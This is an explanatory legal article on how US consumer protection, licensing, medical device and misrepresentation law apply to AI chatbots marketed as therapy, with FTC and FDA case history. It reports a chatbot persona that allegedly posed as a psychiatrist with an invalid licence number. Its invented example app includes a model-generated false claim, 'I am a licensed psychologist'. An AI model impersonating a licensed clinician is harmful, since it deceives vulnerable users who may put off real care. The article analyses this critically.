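# Consumer protection and misrepresentation law for AI products marketed as therapy

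## What a therapeutic claim is and which laws reach it

A therapeutic claim is a statement that a product diagnoses, treats, prevents or relieves a mental health condition, or that it does a therapist's work. Companies make such claims for AI chatbots, sometimes explicitly and sometimes by implication. In the United States, four bodies of law apply: consumer protection law, professional licensing law, medical device law, and the law under which injured users can sue, such as fraud law. Most of this law is decades older than the products. A wellness claim is milder, concerning general wellbeing, such as relaxation or mood, and naming no disorder. Regulators mostly leave wellness claims alone, so companies have good reason to describe their products that way, and many disputes are about whether a particular sentence makes a wellness claim or a therapeutic one.

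### Three kinds of chatbot

A therapy chatbot is a conversational AI product that its maker builds or sells for mental health support. Woebot and Wysa are the best-known older ones. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) recounts that they started with decision trees and scripted rules. Newer products compose their replies with large language models, the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT. The meditation company Headspace has one called Ebb. In *Real-World Use of a Mental Health AI Companion* (Callahan, Tanner and colleagues, 2026), Headspace staff describe Ebb as a tool for "subclinical guidance", which implies that it does not treat anyone.

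A companion chatbot acts as a friend, partner or character. Replika is one, and Character.AI offers many. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is not sold for mental health, though people often use it for that.

A companion chatbot can fall into either of these categories, depending on which of its advertisements one reads. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) groups Character.AI with ChatGPT among products that do not claim to address mental health. But *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) lists Replika alongside Woebot as a product explicitly marketed for mental health support.

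Far more people use general-purpose AI products than specialised mental health ones. In West Health-Gallup's survey question *AI tools used*, 51% of US adults said they had ever used a general conversational tool and 2% a mental health chatbot or app. The gap looks narrower in Britain. Among people there who had used a chatbot for mental health support, 66% had used a general-purpose one and 29% a specialised one, according to Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*.

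The most reliable American figure on the use of AI for mental health comes from KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation. It surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 16% had used AI for information or advice about their mental health in the past year. About half of US adults use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center (2026), so 16% of adults is roughly a third of chatbot users.

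Other estimates run from 3% to 70% of AI users. Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026) reviewed the surveys in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* and settled on about 27%. Much of the spread comes from the questions, since only some surveys count companionship. The 3% seems to be Anthropic's count of emotional conversations with its chatbot Claude, which is a share of conversations, not people. Polls that verified who was answering averaged 19%, against about 36% for polls that did not, which is a reason to lean towards the lower numbers.

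In November 2025, 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 used AI chatbots for mental health advice, up from 13.1% a year earlier, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). A similar share, 19.8%, had received counselling from a professional. Using AI for companionship is a separate habit, and it is more common among teenagers. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites surveys in which 16% of US adults had used AI for companionship and 52% of US teenagers did so regularly.

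The law applies most directly to companies that advertise therapy, but these numbers show that their products have the fewest users.

Regulators worry partly about what people give up because they believe a claim. In KFF's survey, only 42% of adults who had used AI for mental health followed up with a mental health professional. Among AI users surveyed by Ueda and colleagues who had ever seen a professional, 28% said they had gone less often since starting to use the tools. The Ueda sample was an unrepresentative online panel of adults under 50, and neither figure shows that chatbots, let alone their marketing, caused people to seek less professional care.

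### Where a claim can appear

A company can make a therapeutic claim in an advertisement, in a product's name, or in an app-store listing through the subtitle, screenshots and choice of category. A company that takes legal advice on its advertisements may give the listing much less thought. Dartmouth College called its research chatbot Therabot, and a company that sold a product under a name like that would be making an implied claim through the name alone.

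The chatbot can also make the claim itself, in conversation. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 after a state investigator posed as a patient and talked to a character called "Emilie". *U.S. states are all over the map on how to regulate AI* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that the character presented itself as a psychiatrist, gave a licence number that the state says is invalid, and offered to assess whether medication might help.

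Proving claims of this sort takes different evidence from proving advertising claims. An advertisement is a fixed text that somebody at the company approved. The model generates a chat reply on the spot, possibly in words nobody at the company has seen, and the next user may get a different answer. A regulator who wants evidence has to chat with the model or obtain the logs.

### Four bodies of law

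Consumer protection law starts from the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it involves a representation or omission likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a matter that affects their choices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money. Advertisers must also have adequate evidence for an objective claim before making it, a requirement known as substantiation. A practice can be unfair without any false statement if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC can order a company to stop and can sometimes win refunds, but in most cases it can seek fines only from a company that has broken an existing order or a specific rule. State attorneys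 general enforce similar state statutes, many of which allow fines for a first offence. The law firm DLA Piper's *A legislative and enforcement outlook for mental health chatbots* (2025) notes that they can use this authority against chatbot companies at any time, without a new AI law.

Licensing law reserves certain work and titles for people who hold a state licence. The licence assures clients of things they cannot easily check: clinical training, a code of ethics, a duty to report danger, and supervision by a board. A state can prove either unlicensed practice, which means doing the reserved work, such as diagnosing or treating a mental disorder, or holding out, which means presenting oneself or a product as a licensed professional, whether or not any treatment follows. It generally need not show that anyone was harmed, and skill is no defence. Licensing boards, state departments and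 attorneys general enforce these statutes with orders to stop, fines and injunctions, and in many states prosecutors can bring criminal charges. The older statutes were written for human practitioners. Illinois addressed this in August 2025 by forbidding any company to "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer therapy" to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

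Whether medical device law covers a product depends on its intended use, which is the purpose its maker gives it, as shown by its claims and design. Software that a company intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease, including a mental disorder, can be a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether and how it may be sold. To win a case, the government must prove the intended use and show that the company sold the product without an authorisation it needed or broke some other device rule. It need not prove the claim false, so a chatbot that relieves depression can still be an illegal device. Under consumer protection law, good evidence that the chatbot works would usually decide the case for the company. The FDA typically begins with a warning letter, which can lead to seizure, an injunction or, in serious cases, prosecution. It can also decide not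 to enforce the rules, as it has for some software it considers low-risk.

A weakness of the intended-use test is that the maker supplies much of the evidence. In *The Impact of GenAI on Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, a presentation to an FDA advisory committee for the American Psychological Association, Wright (2025) sorted consumer chatbots by their makers' claims. The FDA regulates chatbots whose makers say they can "diagnose, treat or cure" a disorder, while those marketed for stress or emotional wellbeing stay unregulated. In November 2025, Wright knew of no AI chatbot that the FDA had cleared. Bodner and colleagues suspect that the makers of some chatbots already provide what the formal definitions call therapy but deny it to avoid regulators' attention. The American Psychological Association has asked policymakers to close this gap between a product's stated purpose and how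 the public uses it.

Private claims belong to the injured person, or to the family after a death, and the usual remedy is money. Fraud requires a false statement of fact by someone who knew it was false or did not care, and who meant the listener to rely on it. The listener must have reasonably relied on the statement and been harmed as a result. For negligent misrepresentation, carelessness about the truth is enough. Product liability does not require a false statement. The claimant argues that a defective design or a missing warning caused an injury, but in chatbot cases the parties may first dispute whether software counts as a product. Most state consumer protection statutes also give injured people a private right of action, which lets them sue under the statute themselves. The federal statutes that the FTC and the FDA enforce against misleading claims and unauthorised devices do not,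 so a user who thinks an app is an unapproved device can complain to the FDA but cannot sue on that ground alone.

### Federal and state powers

Federal and state authority partly overlap. Device regulation is mainly federal. The states handle licensing, and there is no federal licence to practise psychology. Both levels of government police deceptive advertising, often pursuing the same company over the same advertisement. Fraud and product liability are mostly governed by state law, which judges developed case by case and which varies by state.

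Federal law prevails when it conflicts with state law. Congress has barred states from imposing requirements on medical devices that differ from or add to the federal ones. But courts have applied that rule mainly to devices that passed the FDA's most demanding review, so it offers little protection to a chatbot the agency has never examined.

Anyone can download these products, but the laws that apply to them vary by state. By Lopopolo's count, six states had acted against AI chatbots that offer something close to mental health care by July 2026, and they had done so in four different ways. A chatbot could comply with Utah's disclosure rules and still be providing therapy illegally in Illinois.

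### The example app

An invented example makes these tests easier to compare. A company sells a chatbot app by subscription to adults across the United States. The company wrote four statements about the app for its advertisements and app-store page, and the model generated a fifth in a conversation with a user.

One of the statements mentions cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking treatment in which patients learn to notice and test the thoughts that feed their distress, and to change the habits that keep it going, for example by facing a feared situation in small steps. Therapists use it widely for anxiety disorders and depression. Its exercises are easy to write down, which is one reason app makers like it.

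1. **"Helps you feel calmer."** This is a wellness claim, and consumer protection law is the first to engage. The issue is whether so vague a sentence is an objective claim that needs evidence, or sales talk that no reasonable buyer takes as fact. The FDA does not regulate low-risk products that make only claims of this kind.
2. **"Eases anxiety with CBT techniques."** Device law comes first here, because "anxiety" is the name of an everyday feeling and also of a group of disorders, and the intended use depends on which of them the company means. The second half of the sentence is a factual statement about what the app contains, and the FTC could check it.
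3. **"Clinically proven to reduce depression."** Consumer protection law comes first, since the company is asserting that proof exists and must have held it before it advertised. The claim plainly affects choices. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 36% of US adults thought chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for support with depression and 17% thought the reverse, so a promise of proof answers the very doubt that might stop a sale. Device law follows close behind, because depression is a disorder.
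4. **"Your AI therapist."** This engages licensing law, as a possible case of holding out. Much depends on the state, since some protect the bare word "therapist" and others only longer titles such as "licensed marriage and family therapist". It is also open to argument whether "AI" tells the reader that no licensed human is involved.
5. **"I am a licensed psychologist."** Licensing law comes first again, and the statement is simply false. It is also the likeliest of the five to lead to a private claim, from a user who believed it and put off seeing a real psychologist. Such a user would do better to plead negligence than fraud, at least to begin with: fraud requires somebody who knew the statement was false or did not care, and the company can answer that nobody there ever made it.

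## How the FTC judged health apps before generative AI

The first three statements of the example app are ordinary advertising claims about what a product does. The FTC had judged such claims for decades before health apps existed, mostly for pills and foods, and it applied the same law to the apps. Section 5 of the FTC Act generally bans unfair and deceptive practices, and section 12 bans false advertisements for foods, drugs, devices, services and cosmetics. Under section 15, an advertisement is false if it is misleading in a material respect, including through what it leaves out. The FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance* of December 2022 gives the fullest account of how the agency applies these sections to health products. It is staff guidance without the force of law, but it draws on more than 200 cases, and several of its examples are about apps or software.

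To decide whether a health claim is deceptive, the FTC works out what message the ad conveys, expressly or by implication, and whether that message would matter to a buyer. It then asks what evidence the seller had when the ad ran.

### What the ad conveys

The FTC (1983) set out the test it still uses for deception in a letter to the chairman of a House committee. Under this test, the FTC can find a claim deceptive without identifying a customer who was fooled, but sellers are not liable for every foolish interpretation. The commissioners repeated an example from a 1963 case, in which a bakery can still sell "Danish pastry" even though a few people may believe that all of it comes from Denmark.

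The FTC judges an ad by its net impression, the message that its words, product name, pictures and layout together convey to a reasonable consumer. An express claim is stated directly, but an implied claim has to be inferred from the ad as a whole. In one example from the FTC's 2022 guidance, an ad promises that a herbal supplement boosts the immune system in winter, without mentioning any illness. But the product is called "Cold Away" and the pictures show people sneezing, so the ad probably conveys that the supplement prevents colds, and the seller needs evidence that it does.

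Only a significant minority of consumers need to read the ad this way, and the Commission has accepted shares between 10% and 22%. If an ad has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The FTC can rely on its own reading when the meaning is clear enough, and otherwise turns to evidence such as consumer surveys. When a company aims an ad at a particular group, the agency considers how an ordinary member of that group would read it. The FTC's example in 1983 was terminally ill people, who may be especially susceptible to promises of a cure. It could reason similarly about ads aimed at people searching for help with depression.

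The FDA's leniency towards wellness claims doesn't protect a company from the FTC. The FTC goes through the same steps for any objective health claim, regardless of how FDA law classifies it.

### When a disclaimer works

The FTC treats a disclaimer as part of the ad, so it again looks at the net impression. A disclaimer is inadequate if a significant minority of consumers still come away with the misleading claim. Advertisers can use one to clarify an ambiguous claim, but not to contradict a plain one.

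The FTC's guidance gives examples of disclaimers that work and disclaimers that fail. Nasal strips may reduce the sound of snoring without treating sleep apnoea, a dangerous condition whose main symptom is snoring. A notice explaining this is likely to work if it is right beside the claim in type of the same size, but unlikely to work in fine print at the bottom of the page. In the other example, an app-store description tells people with acne that flashing lights from their phone "will be your salvation". A notice just below, in the same type, states that the app is for entertainment only and not for treating any disease. The notice is easy to see, but it fails because it contradicts the ad's promise. The example resembles AcneApp, whose sellers settled with the FTC in 2011 in one of the agency's first cases about health apps.

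An online disclosure should be unavoidable, so it shouldn't be placed behind a link. When a chatbot company advertises therapy but says in its terms of service that it doesn't provide it, the disclaimer contradicts the advertising, and users can avoid seeing it.

Softening a claim does little to protect a seller. FTC staff consider "may" and "helps" inadequate qualifiers, and they expect consumers to take "promising" or "preliminary" as praise. A seller with limited evidence has to tell people plainly that the evidence is limited.

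### Whether the claim matters to buyers

The FTC presumes that express claims, and implied claims the seller intended, are material, meaning likely to affect what consumers choose or do. It also treats claims as material if they significantly involve health or safety, so sellers of health products seldom win by arguing that a claim was immaterial.

The FTC generally does not pursue obvious exaggeration, known as puffery, or subjective claims about taste, feel, appearance or smell. But it decides case by case what counts as puffery. It once refused to excuse an ad that called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the rest of the ad encouraged buyers to believe it.

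### What evidence the seller must hold

In 1972 the FTC decided *Pfizer*, a case about a remedy for minor burns and sunburn. According to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review note on the decision, an advertiser without a reasonable basis for a claim breaks the law even if the claim is true. The FTC (1984) later explained that this is because an objective claim also implies that there is a good reason to believe it, and consumers would rely on the claim less if they knew there was none.

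A company that advertises before running its trial breaks the law, even if the trial later succeeds. The FTC may still consider the later evidence when deciding whether a case is worth bringing, whether apparent gaps in the earlier evidence mattered, or how broad an order should be.

How much evidence is enough depends on six considerations, known as the Pfizer factors:

- the type of product
- the type of claim
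- the benefits of a truthful claim
- the cost of developing evidence for it
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

Several of these factors weigh against mental health claims. The FTC is stricter when a placebo might produce the claimed benefit or when the condition varies naturally, and both are true of depression. It also considers the harm to a person who gives up a better treatment because of an ad.

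For health products, the factors lead the FTC to require "competent and reliable scientific evidence". This means research that qualified experts have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate and reliable. The quality and amount of research must also be sufficient to support the claim, given everything else known on the subject. Customer testimonials and satisfaction surveys never meet this standard.

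A seller that claims to have proof must meet a further requirement. Writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, Judge Srinivasan (2015) distinguished efficacy claims from establishment claims in *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC*. A seller makes an efficacy claim by saying that a product works, and the Pfizer factors determine what evidence the seller needs. A seller makes an establishment claim by saying that science has shown the product works. If the ad names a particular kind of proof, the seller must have exactly that kind. If the ad only uses a phrase such as "medically proven", the seller must have evidence that would satisfy the relevant scientific community.

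### The POM Wonderful ruling

POM Wonderful sold pomegranate juice and supplements with ads that cited medical studies on heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. One study followed 19 patients with narrowed arteries, ten of whom drank the juice for a year, and reported that a measure of arterial plaque fell by up to 30% in those ten. POM kept advertising the 30% figure after two larger randomised trials, with 73 and 289 patients, found no significant difference between the juice and a placebo drink.

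The Commission found 36 ads and promotional items deceptive, and the court upheld its finding of liability. The FTC had concluded from medical experts' evidence that claims to treat or prevent these diseases needed randomised controlled trials, which assign people by chance to receive the product or join a comparison group. POM, which had spent more than $35 million on research, objected that such trials were too onerous. Srinivasan rejected the objection because POM had chosen to make claims that needed them. A company that cannot afford a trial can still advertise weaker evidence if it effectively discloses that evidence's limits.

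The Commission had ordered POM to have at least two such trials before making any future disease claim, but the court reduced this to one. Although the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, a restriction on future advertising must reasonably fit the harm it is meant to prevent. A blanket two-trial rule could keep a true and useful claim from the public even if one large trial had proved it. The FTC's experts had wanted two trials for heart disease but thought one could be enough for the other two conditions.

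In POM, the court was reviewing an order against one company. For general health claims, that order required competent and reliable evidence without specifying trials, so the case does not mean that every health claim needs one randomised trial, as people sometimes assume. The finding that trials were necessary rested on testimony from cardiologists and urologists, among others. In a depression case, the FTC would need testimony from psychiatrists or psychologists, who would very likely also require trials. The Commission required double-blinding only where feasible, which helps chatbot makers because their trial participants usually know whether they are talking to a chatbot.

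POM's former president, Matthew Tupper, argued that he should not be personally liable because an owner had the final say on the ads. He lost because he had taken part in the advertising and had authority over it. The FTC could order him to stop without proving that he knew the ads were misleading. An app founder who edits the marketing copy is in much the same position.

### The 2022 guidance and its critics

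In the 2022 guidance, FTC staff went further than the POM court had needed to, writing that health benefit claims will generally need randomised controlled human trials. They set no fixed number of trials, and they prefer one good study to several poor ones.

One of their examples involves a claim similar to those therapy apps make. A company tests a home brain-stimulation device on people with depression in a randomised, double-blind trial with eight validated measures of symptoms. The treated group does significantly better on one measure and no differently on the other seven. The company cannot use the result. If the device did nothing, and the eight measures were independent with a 5% false-positive rate each, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Symptom scales overlap, so the true chance would probably be lower, but still well above 5%.

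Other examples cover mistakes an app company could easily make. Improvement since the start of a study proves little unless the treated group improved more than the control group. A statistically significant result can still be too small to matter to anyone's health. A trial supports claims only about the product, people and outcomes it tested.

Industry lawyers objected to the guidance. The law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Misguided* that the FTC had been trying since about 2010 to impose a drug-level standard on products that are not drugs. On the older view, controlled trials were the most reliable evidence but not the only acceptable kind. This objection has some force for wellness claims, because the Commission in POM expressly declined to decide what evidence general health claims require. It is much weaker for a claim to treat depression, because the POM court accepted that claims of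 that sort need trials.

### The melanoma apps and Lumosity

In February 2015 the FTC announced cases against the sellers of MelApp and Mole Detective. Users photographed a mole, entered other information, and received a melanoma risk of low, medium or high. According to the FTC, the sellers claimed that the apps analysed this risk accurately, even at an early stage of the disease, but lacked adequate evidence. The FTC also alleged that MelApp's seller falsely claimed the app's accuracy was scientifically proven.

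The FTC collected little money in these cases. MelApp's maker, Health Discovery Corporation, paid $17,963, and Mole Detective's original developer and her company paid $3,930. Avrom Lasarow, who later marketed Mole Detective, settled in August 2015 for $58,623.42, but the FTC agreed to suspend the whole amount because he could not pay. The restrictions on future advertising were a greater burden. MelApp's maker and Mole Detective's developer could not again claim that an app detects melanoma unless the app itself had undergone human clinical testing.

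Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen voted against all of these settlements. In a dissent quoted in Happi's *FTC Cracks Down on Melanoma Detection Apps* (2015), she wrote that there was "little reason to think" that consumers took the ads to promise a dermatologist's accuracy. The disagreement was about the ads' net impression, which affects how much evidence a seller needs, because an app that claims to match a doctor has to be tested against doctors. A company that sells an "AI therapist" could similarly argue that it never promised anything as good as a human therapist.

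The Lumosity case of January 2016 involved far more money. Lumos Labs sold a set of 40 "brain training" games, at prices from $14.95 a month to $299.95 for life. The company advertised that 10 to 15 minutes of play, three or four times a week, could help users reach their "full potential in every aspect of life". The FTC charged it with three groups of claims:

- that the games improved performance at work, at school, in athletics and in everyday tasks
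- that they delayed age-related cognitive decline and protected against dementia and Alzheimer's disease
- that they reduced cognitive impairment linked to conditions including stroke, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD)

The company had also made an establishment claim, meaning it said that scientific studies proved these benefits. The FTC alleged that it lacked the scientific evidence to support this. A brain-training example in the FTC's later guidance shows how a company can have a real study that doesn't support its ad. Users in the example improve on laboratory tests of working memory, the short-term handling of things like numbers, but the ad shows a man trying to remember where he left his keys. That uses a different kind of memory, which the study did not test.

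The order against Lumos Labs carried a $50 million judgment, which the FTC agreed to suspend because of the company's finances once it had paid $2 million. The company also had to tell subscribers on automatic renewal about the case and give them an easy way to cancel. Of the early software cases, this is the closest to a therapeutic claim for a chatbot, because the company's claims covered PTSD and ADHD, which are psychiatric diagnoses. It is a modest precedent, though, because neither Lumosity nor the melanoma apps went to trial, and no court examined their evidence as the POM court examined the juice studies.

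### BetterHelp and Cerebral

The FTC's best-known cases against online therapy companies concerned confidentiality. BetterHelp, which connects clients with human therapists, told people signing up that their health information would stay private apart from limited uses such as counselling. In March 2023 the FTC alleged that the company had given email addresses, IP addresses and information from its intake questionnaire to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million for refunds, without admitting wrongdoing.

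Cerebral, a telehealth company that offered therapy and psychiatric medication, had promised "safe, secure, and discreet" services. In April 2024 the FTC alleged that Cerebral had passed the data of nearly 3.2 million people to companies including LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok through tracking tools on its website and apps. Cerebral agreed to pay more than $5.1 million in refunds over its cancellation practices. It also accepted a $10 million civil penalty but had to pay only $2 million because it could not afford the rest.

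Cases like these are easier to prove than cases over whether an app relieves depression. The FTC had to compare the company's promise with its data flows, which required neither a clinical trial nor testimony from an expert on depression. An AI company that calls its chatbot private while using the conversations for advertising would face the same legal risk, whether or not the chatbot helps anyone.

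### What AMG Capital took away

For decades, the FTC recovered money for consumers by suing under section 13(b) of the FTC Act. That section authorises the agency to ask a federal court to enjoin violations of the laws it enforces (Fair, 2019). It does not mention refunds, but lower courts had allowed them. In April 2021, the Supreme Court unanimously held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that section 13(b) does not authorise such monetary awards. The case concerned a payday lender that had been ordered to pay $1.27 billion.

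The FTC can still stop a deceptive ad, but to win refunds from a company that refuses to settle, it now generally has to use section 19. If the company broke a specific FTC rule, or certain statutes that Congress treats the same way, the agency can go straight to court. Otherwise it must first win an administrative case and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That can take years. In POM, which didn't involve refunds, the agency filed its complaint in September 2010 and the appeal court ruled in January 2015.

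False claims about whether a health app works usually break no specific rule, so the FTC would have much less leverage today in a case like Lumosity. Companies can still agree to pay, as BetterHelp did in 2023. Cerebral's larger bill had firmer legal support because the FTC also relied on two statutes that allow civil penalties, one on online subscriptions and one on addiction treatment services. In April 2023, the agency sent nearly 700 companies formal notice of earlier decisions on unsubstantiated claims. A company that knowingly engages in a practice the FTC condemned in those decisions risks a civil penalty, which in 2023 was up to $50,120 per violation. AMG did not affect the separate powers of state attorneys general.

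### The example app's first three statements

"Helps you feel calmer" is close to the subjective claims that the FTC usually leaves alone. Users can tell whether they feel calmer, though not whether the app is the reason. The FTC would probably never bring a case over this claim on its own. But if the company placed it beside a testimonial from someone whose panic attacks stopped, or gave the app a name like "PanicAway", the net impression would include a treatment claim, and "helps" would not soften it enough.

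A company that says its app "eases anxiety with CBT techniques" is making an express efficacy claim. Reasonable readers could take "anxiety" in its everyday or clinical sense, so the company needs evidence for both. For the clinical disorder, that almost certainly means a randomised trial. CBT has a large research literature, but much of it concerns treatment by human therapists, and the FTC wants evidence that is relevant to the product on sale. Even a trial of the app itself may not be relevant enough if the company has since replaced the underlying model.

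"Clinically proven to reduce depression" is an establishment claim, so before the ad runs, the company needs proof that would satisfy depression researchers. After POM, one well-run randomised trial might be enough if the rest of the evidence agrees with it. A fall in users' average depression scores would not be enough, because many people improve without treatment and there is no control group for comparison. A good result for Dartmouth's Therabot would not be enough either, because it is a different product. A company with one modest trial of its own app could drop "clinically proven" and print users' average improvement beside the control group's, in type of the same size.

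## How the FDA treated therapeutic software up to mid-2025

A company that ran a good trial of its chatbot and reported the results honestly would probably satisfy the FTC, but without the FDA's authorisation it could still be selling an illegal medical device. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised several apps that treat psychiatric disorders. These apps delivered fixed lessons and exercises, and none could hold an open conversation.

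### When software is a medical device

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device to include instruments, machines, implants and any "similar or related article", which is how the definition covers software. According to the FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*, such an article is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing a disease or other condition, or for curing, mitigating, treating or preventing one. An article intended to affect the structure or a function of the body can also be a device. The word "mitigation" is important for therapy apps because a company that promises only to ease the symptoms of a disorder is still describing a device.

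The FDA distinguishes a product's intended use, which is its general purpose, from its indications for use, which specify the condition and the patient group. An app's intended use might be behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders, and its indication might be major depression in adults who already take medication.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) bases intended use on the seller's "objective intent", meaning the purpose that outward evidence shows, regardless of what the founders privately intended. That evidence can include labelling, advertising, spoken or written statements by the company or its representatives, the circumstances in which the company distributes the product, and the product's design. A comparison of the old and new wording by the law firm King & Spalding shows that the FDA added design to the text in 2021. In a chatbot, design evidence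 might be an opening questionnaire that scores symptoms of depression, or a series of exercises taken from a treatment manual for panic disorder.

The FDA can also consider a use that the company knows about but never advertises. As an exception, a maker's knowledge that doctors use its authorised device in an unauthorised way is not enough on its own to change the device's intended use. This exception doesn't help a maker who knows that people with depression rely on its unreviewed chatbot. Read literally, the rule on known uses could cover ChatGPT, because its maker knows that people use it for mental health. In practice, the FDA has paid far more attention to what sellers claim than to what they know.

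### The general wellness policy

The FDA published its policy on wellness products in 2016 and revised it in *General Wellness* (2019). A January 2026 revision kept the core position, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. Under the policy, the agency does not examine whether a product is a device, or enforce the device rules against it, if the maker intends it only for general wellness and it presents a low risk to users and other people.

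General wellness claims usually do not mention a disease. Subjects the FDA accepts include relaxation, stress management, sleep management, mental acuity and self-esteem. The FDA's general wellness policy does not cover claims that a product helps treat an anxiety disorder.

A company may mention a chronic condition if it is well accepted that healthy choices help with that condition and the product encourages those choices. The company has to say that the product "may help to reduce the risk of" the condition or "may help living well with" it. One of the FDA's examples is an app that records sleep, work and exercise, "which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety". Advertising law also applies to these claims. FTC staff consider "may" and "helps" too weak to qualify a health claim, so a company that copies the FDA's wording exactly can still need good evidence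 for what readers take it to mean.

A product fails the low-risk condition if it is invasive or implanted, or if it uses an intervention or technology that could endanger people unless specific controls are applied. The FDA's examples mostly involve physical risks. For instance, a brain-stimulation product sold to improve memory makes a wellness claim but fails because it uses electrical stimulation. None of the examples covers what a product might tell a suicidal user, although bad advice could easily be a safety risk in the ordinary sense. The FDA also recommends checking whether it already regulates products of the same type. From 2017 it regulated software that delivers behavioural therapy, so the developer of a chatbot offering something similar could not be sure the product would count as low-risk.

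The FDA states in the same document that qualifying for the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective. A seller who presented qualification as an endorsement would be making a false claim.

### Exclusions and enforcement discretion

In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed some software from the definition of a device. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, the excluded functions include hospital administration, certain patient records and the display of test results. The most relevant exclusion here covers software intended for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle", provided it is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease or condition.

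The statutory exclusion protects a wellness app more firmly than the FDA's own policy can, because excluded software is not a device and the agency cannot make it one by rewriting its guidance. The exclusion also has no separate requirement that the software be low-risk. But it covers only software unrelated to any medical condition, so an app loses it by claiming to treat one.

Other software meets the definition of a device but poses little risk, and the FDA may exercise enforcement discretion over it. According to the FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019), this means the agency does not currently intend to enforce the device requirements. The product is still a device, and the agency can later decide to enforce them. Enforcement discretion extended beyond relaxation apps. *Evaluating the Efficacy of a Digital Therapeutic (CT-152)*, the protocol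 for a trial of a depression app, mentions other digital tools for patients with major depression that were available on this basis.

The FDA went much further in April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. It stopped requiring makers of psychiatric software to notify it before selling, to register, or to report corrections and recalls, as long as their products created no undue risk. RAPS (2020), a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the agency also waived its special requirements for these products, including clinical data on their use. The policy was intended partly to reduce contact between patients and health care providers. According to Goodwin's *FDA’s COVID-19 Enforcement Policy for Digital Health Devices for Treating Psychiatric Disorders* (2020), it extended to non-prescription versions. For a while, a company could therefore offer software for a psychiatric disorder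 directly to the public without first showing the FDA a trial.

The FDA tied this policy to the public health emergency, which ended in May 2023. After a transition period, companies that had relied on the policy needed an authorisation or another legal basis to sell their products.

### What "cleared" means

The FDA has three main routes to market for devices, and the choice depends on the device's risk and whether a similar product already exists. High-risk devices usually need premarket approval, the most demanding route. Most moderate-risk devices go through the 510(k) route, in which the maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market (the predicate). The maker doesn't always need a new clinical trial, but it does if the rules for that type of device call for clinical data.

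A new kind of low- or moderate-risk device has no predicate, so its maker can use the De Novo route. The maker must show that the device's probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new category of device, with rules that later products in the category must also meet.

A seller can call a device "FDA approved" after premarket approval, but only "cleared" after a successful 510(k), and the clearance applies only to the use that the FDA reviewed. A separate rule treats a device as misbranded if the seller suggests that clearance amounts to official approval. Clearance for depression would not let a company advertise the same app for PTSD, and the company's advertisements could still violate other laws.

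Breakthrough designation gives the maker of a promising device closer contact with FDA reviewers and priority in review, before the agency has decided whether to allow the device onto the market. A company can truthfully say that it has the designation, but an advertisement implying that the FDA had therefore found the product effective would be deceptive.

### reSET and the first authorisation

In September 2017 the FDA authorised reSET, an app from Pear Therapeutics for people with substance use disorder. It was the first product in the FDA's category of computerised behavioural therapy devices for psychiatric disorders. Patients needed a prescription and used the app for 12 weeks alongside outpatient treatment. The FDA's decision summary, published in full by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, describes the app as 61 therapy lessons and a user guide. After most lessons, patients answered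 four to ten multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions and had to get each one right three times. They could then spin a wheel for virtual rewards, which a clinic could turn into real ones.

The main trial randomised 507 people at several treatment centres. One group received the usual therapy. The other had about two hours less face-to-face therapy a week and used a desktop version of reSET. The researchers measured abstinence in weeks 9 to 12 from urine tests and participants' own reports, and counted missing data as failures.

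| Outcome | Usual treatment | Reduced treatment plus reSET |
|---|---|---|
| Abstinent, all participants | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Abstinent, excluding people who mainly used opioids | 17.6% | 40.3% |
| Abstinent, people who mainly used opioids | 15.9% | 5.7% |
| Abstinent, people not abstinent at the start | 3.0% | 10.1% |
| Dropped out of treatment | 36.5% | 27.8% |

The figures circulated at the time, for example in a summary by the law firm Knobbe Martens, were 40.3% against 17.6%. They are fair for the people the authorisation covers, because the FDA left out patients whose main drug was an opioid, a group that did significantly worse with reSET.

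The larger problem is that only the reSET group could earn prizes for clean drug tests and finished lessons. Most prizes were worth about a dollar, and a few $80 to $100. Such rewards are themselves a treatment, so the trial cannot separate the software's effect from that of the prizes. The FDA dealt with this through the label, which presents reSET as an addition to a reward programme and states that nobody has evaluated it without one.

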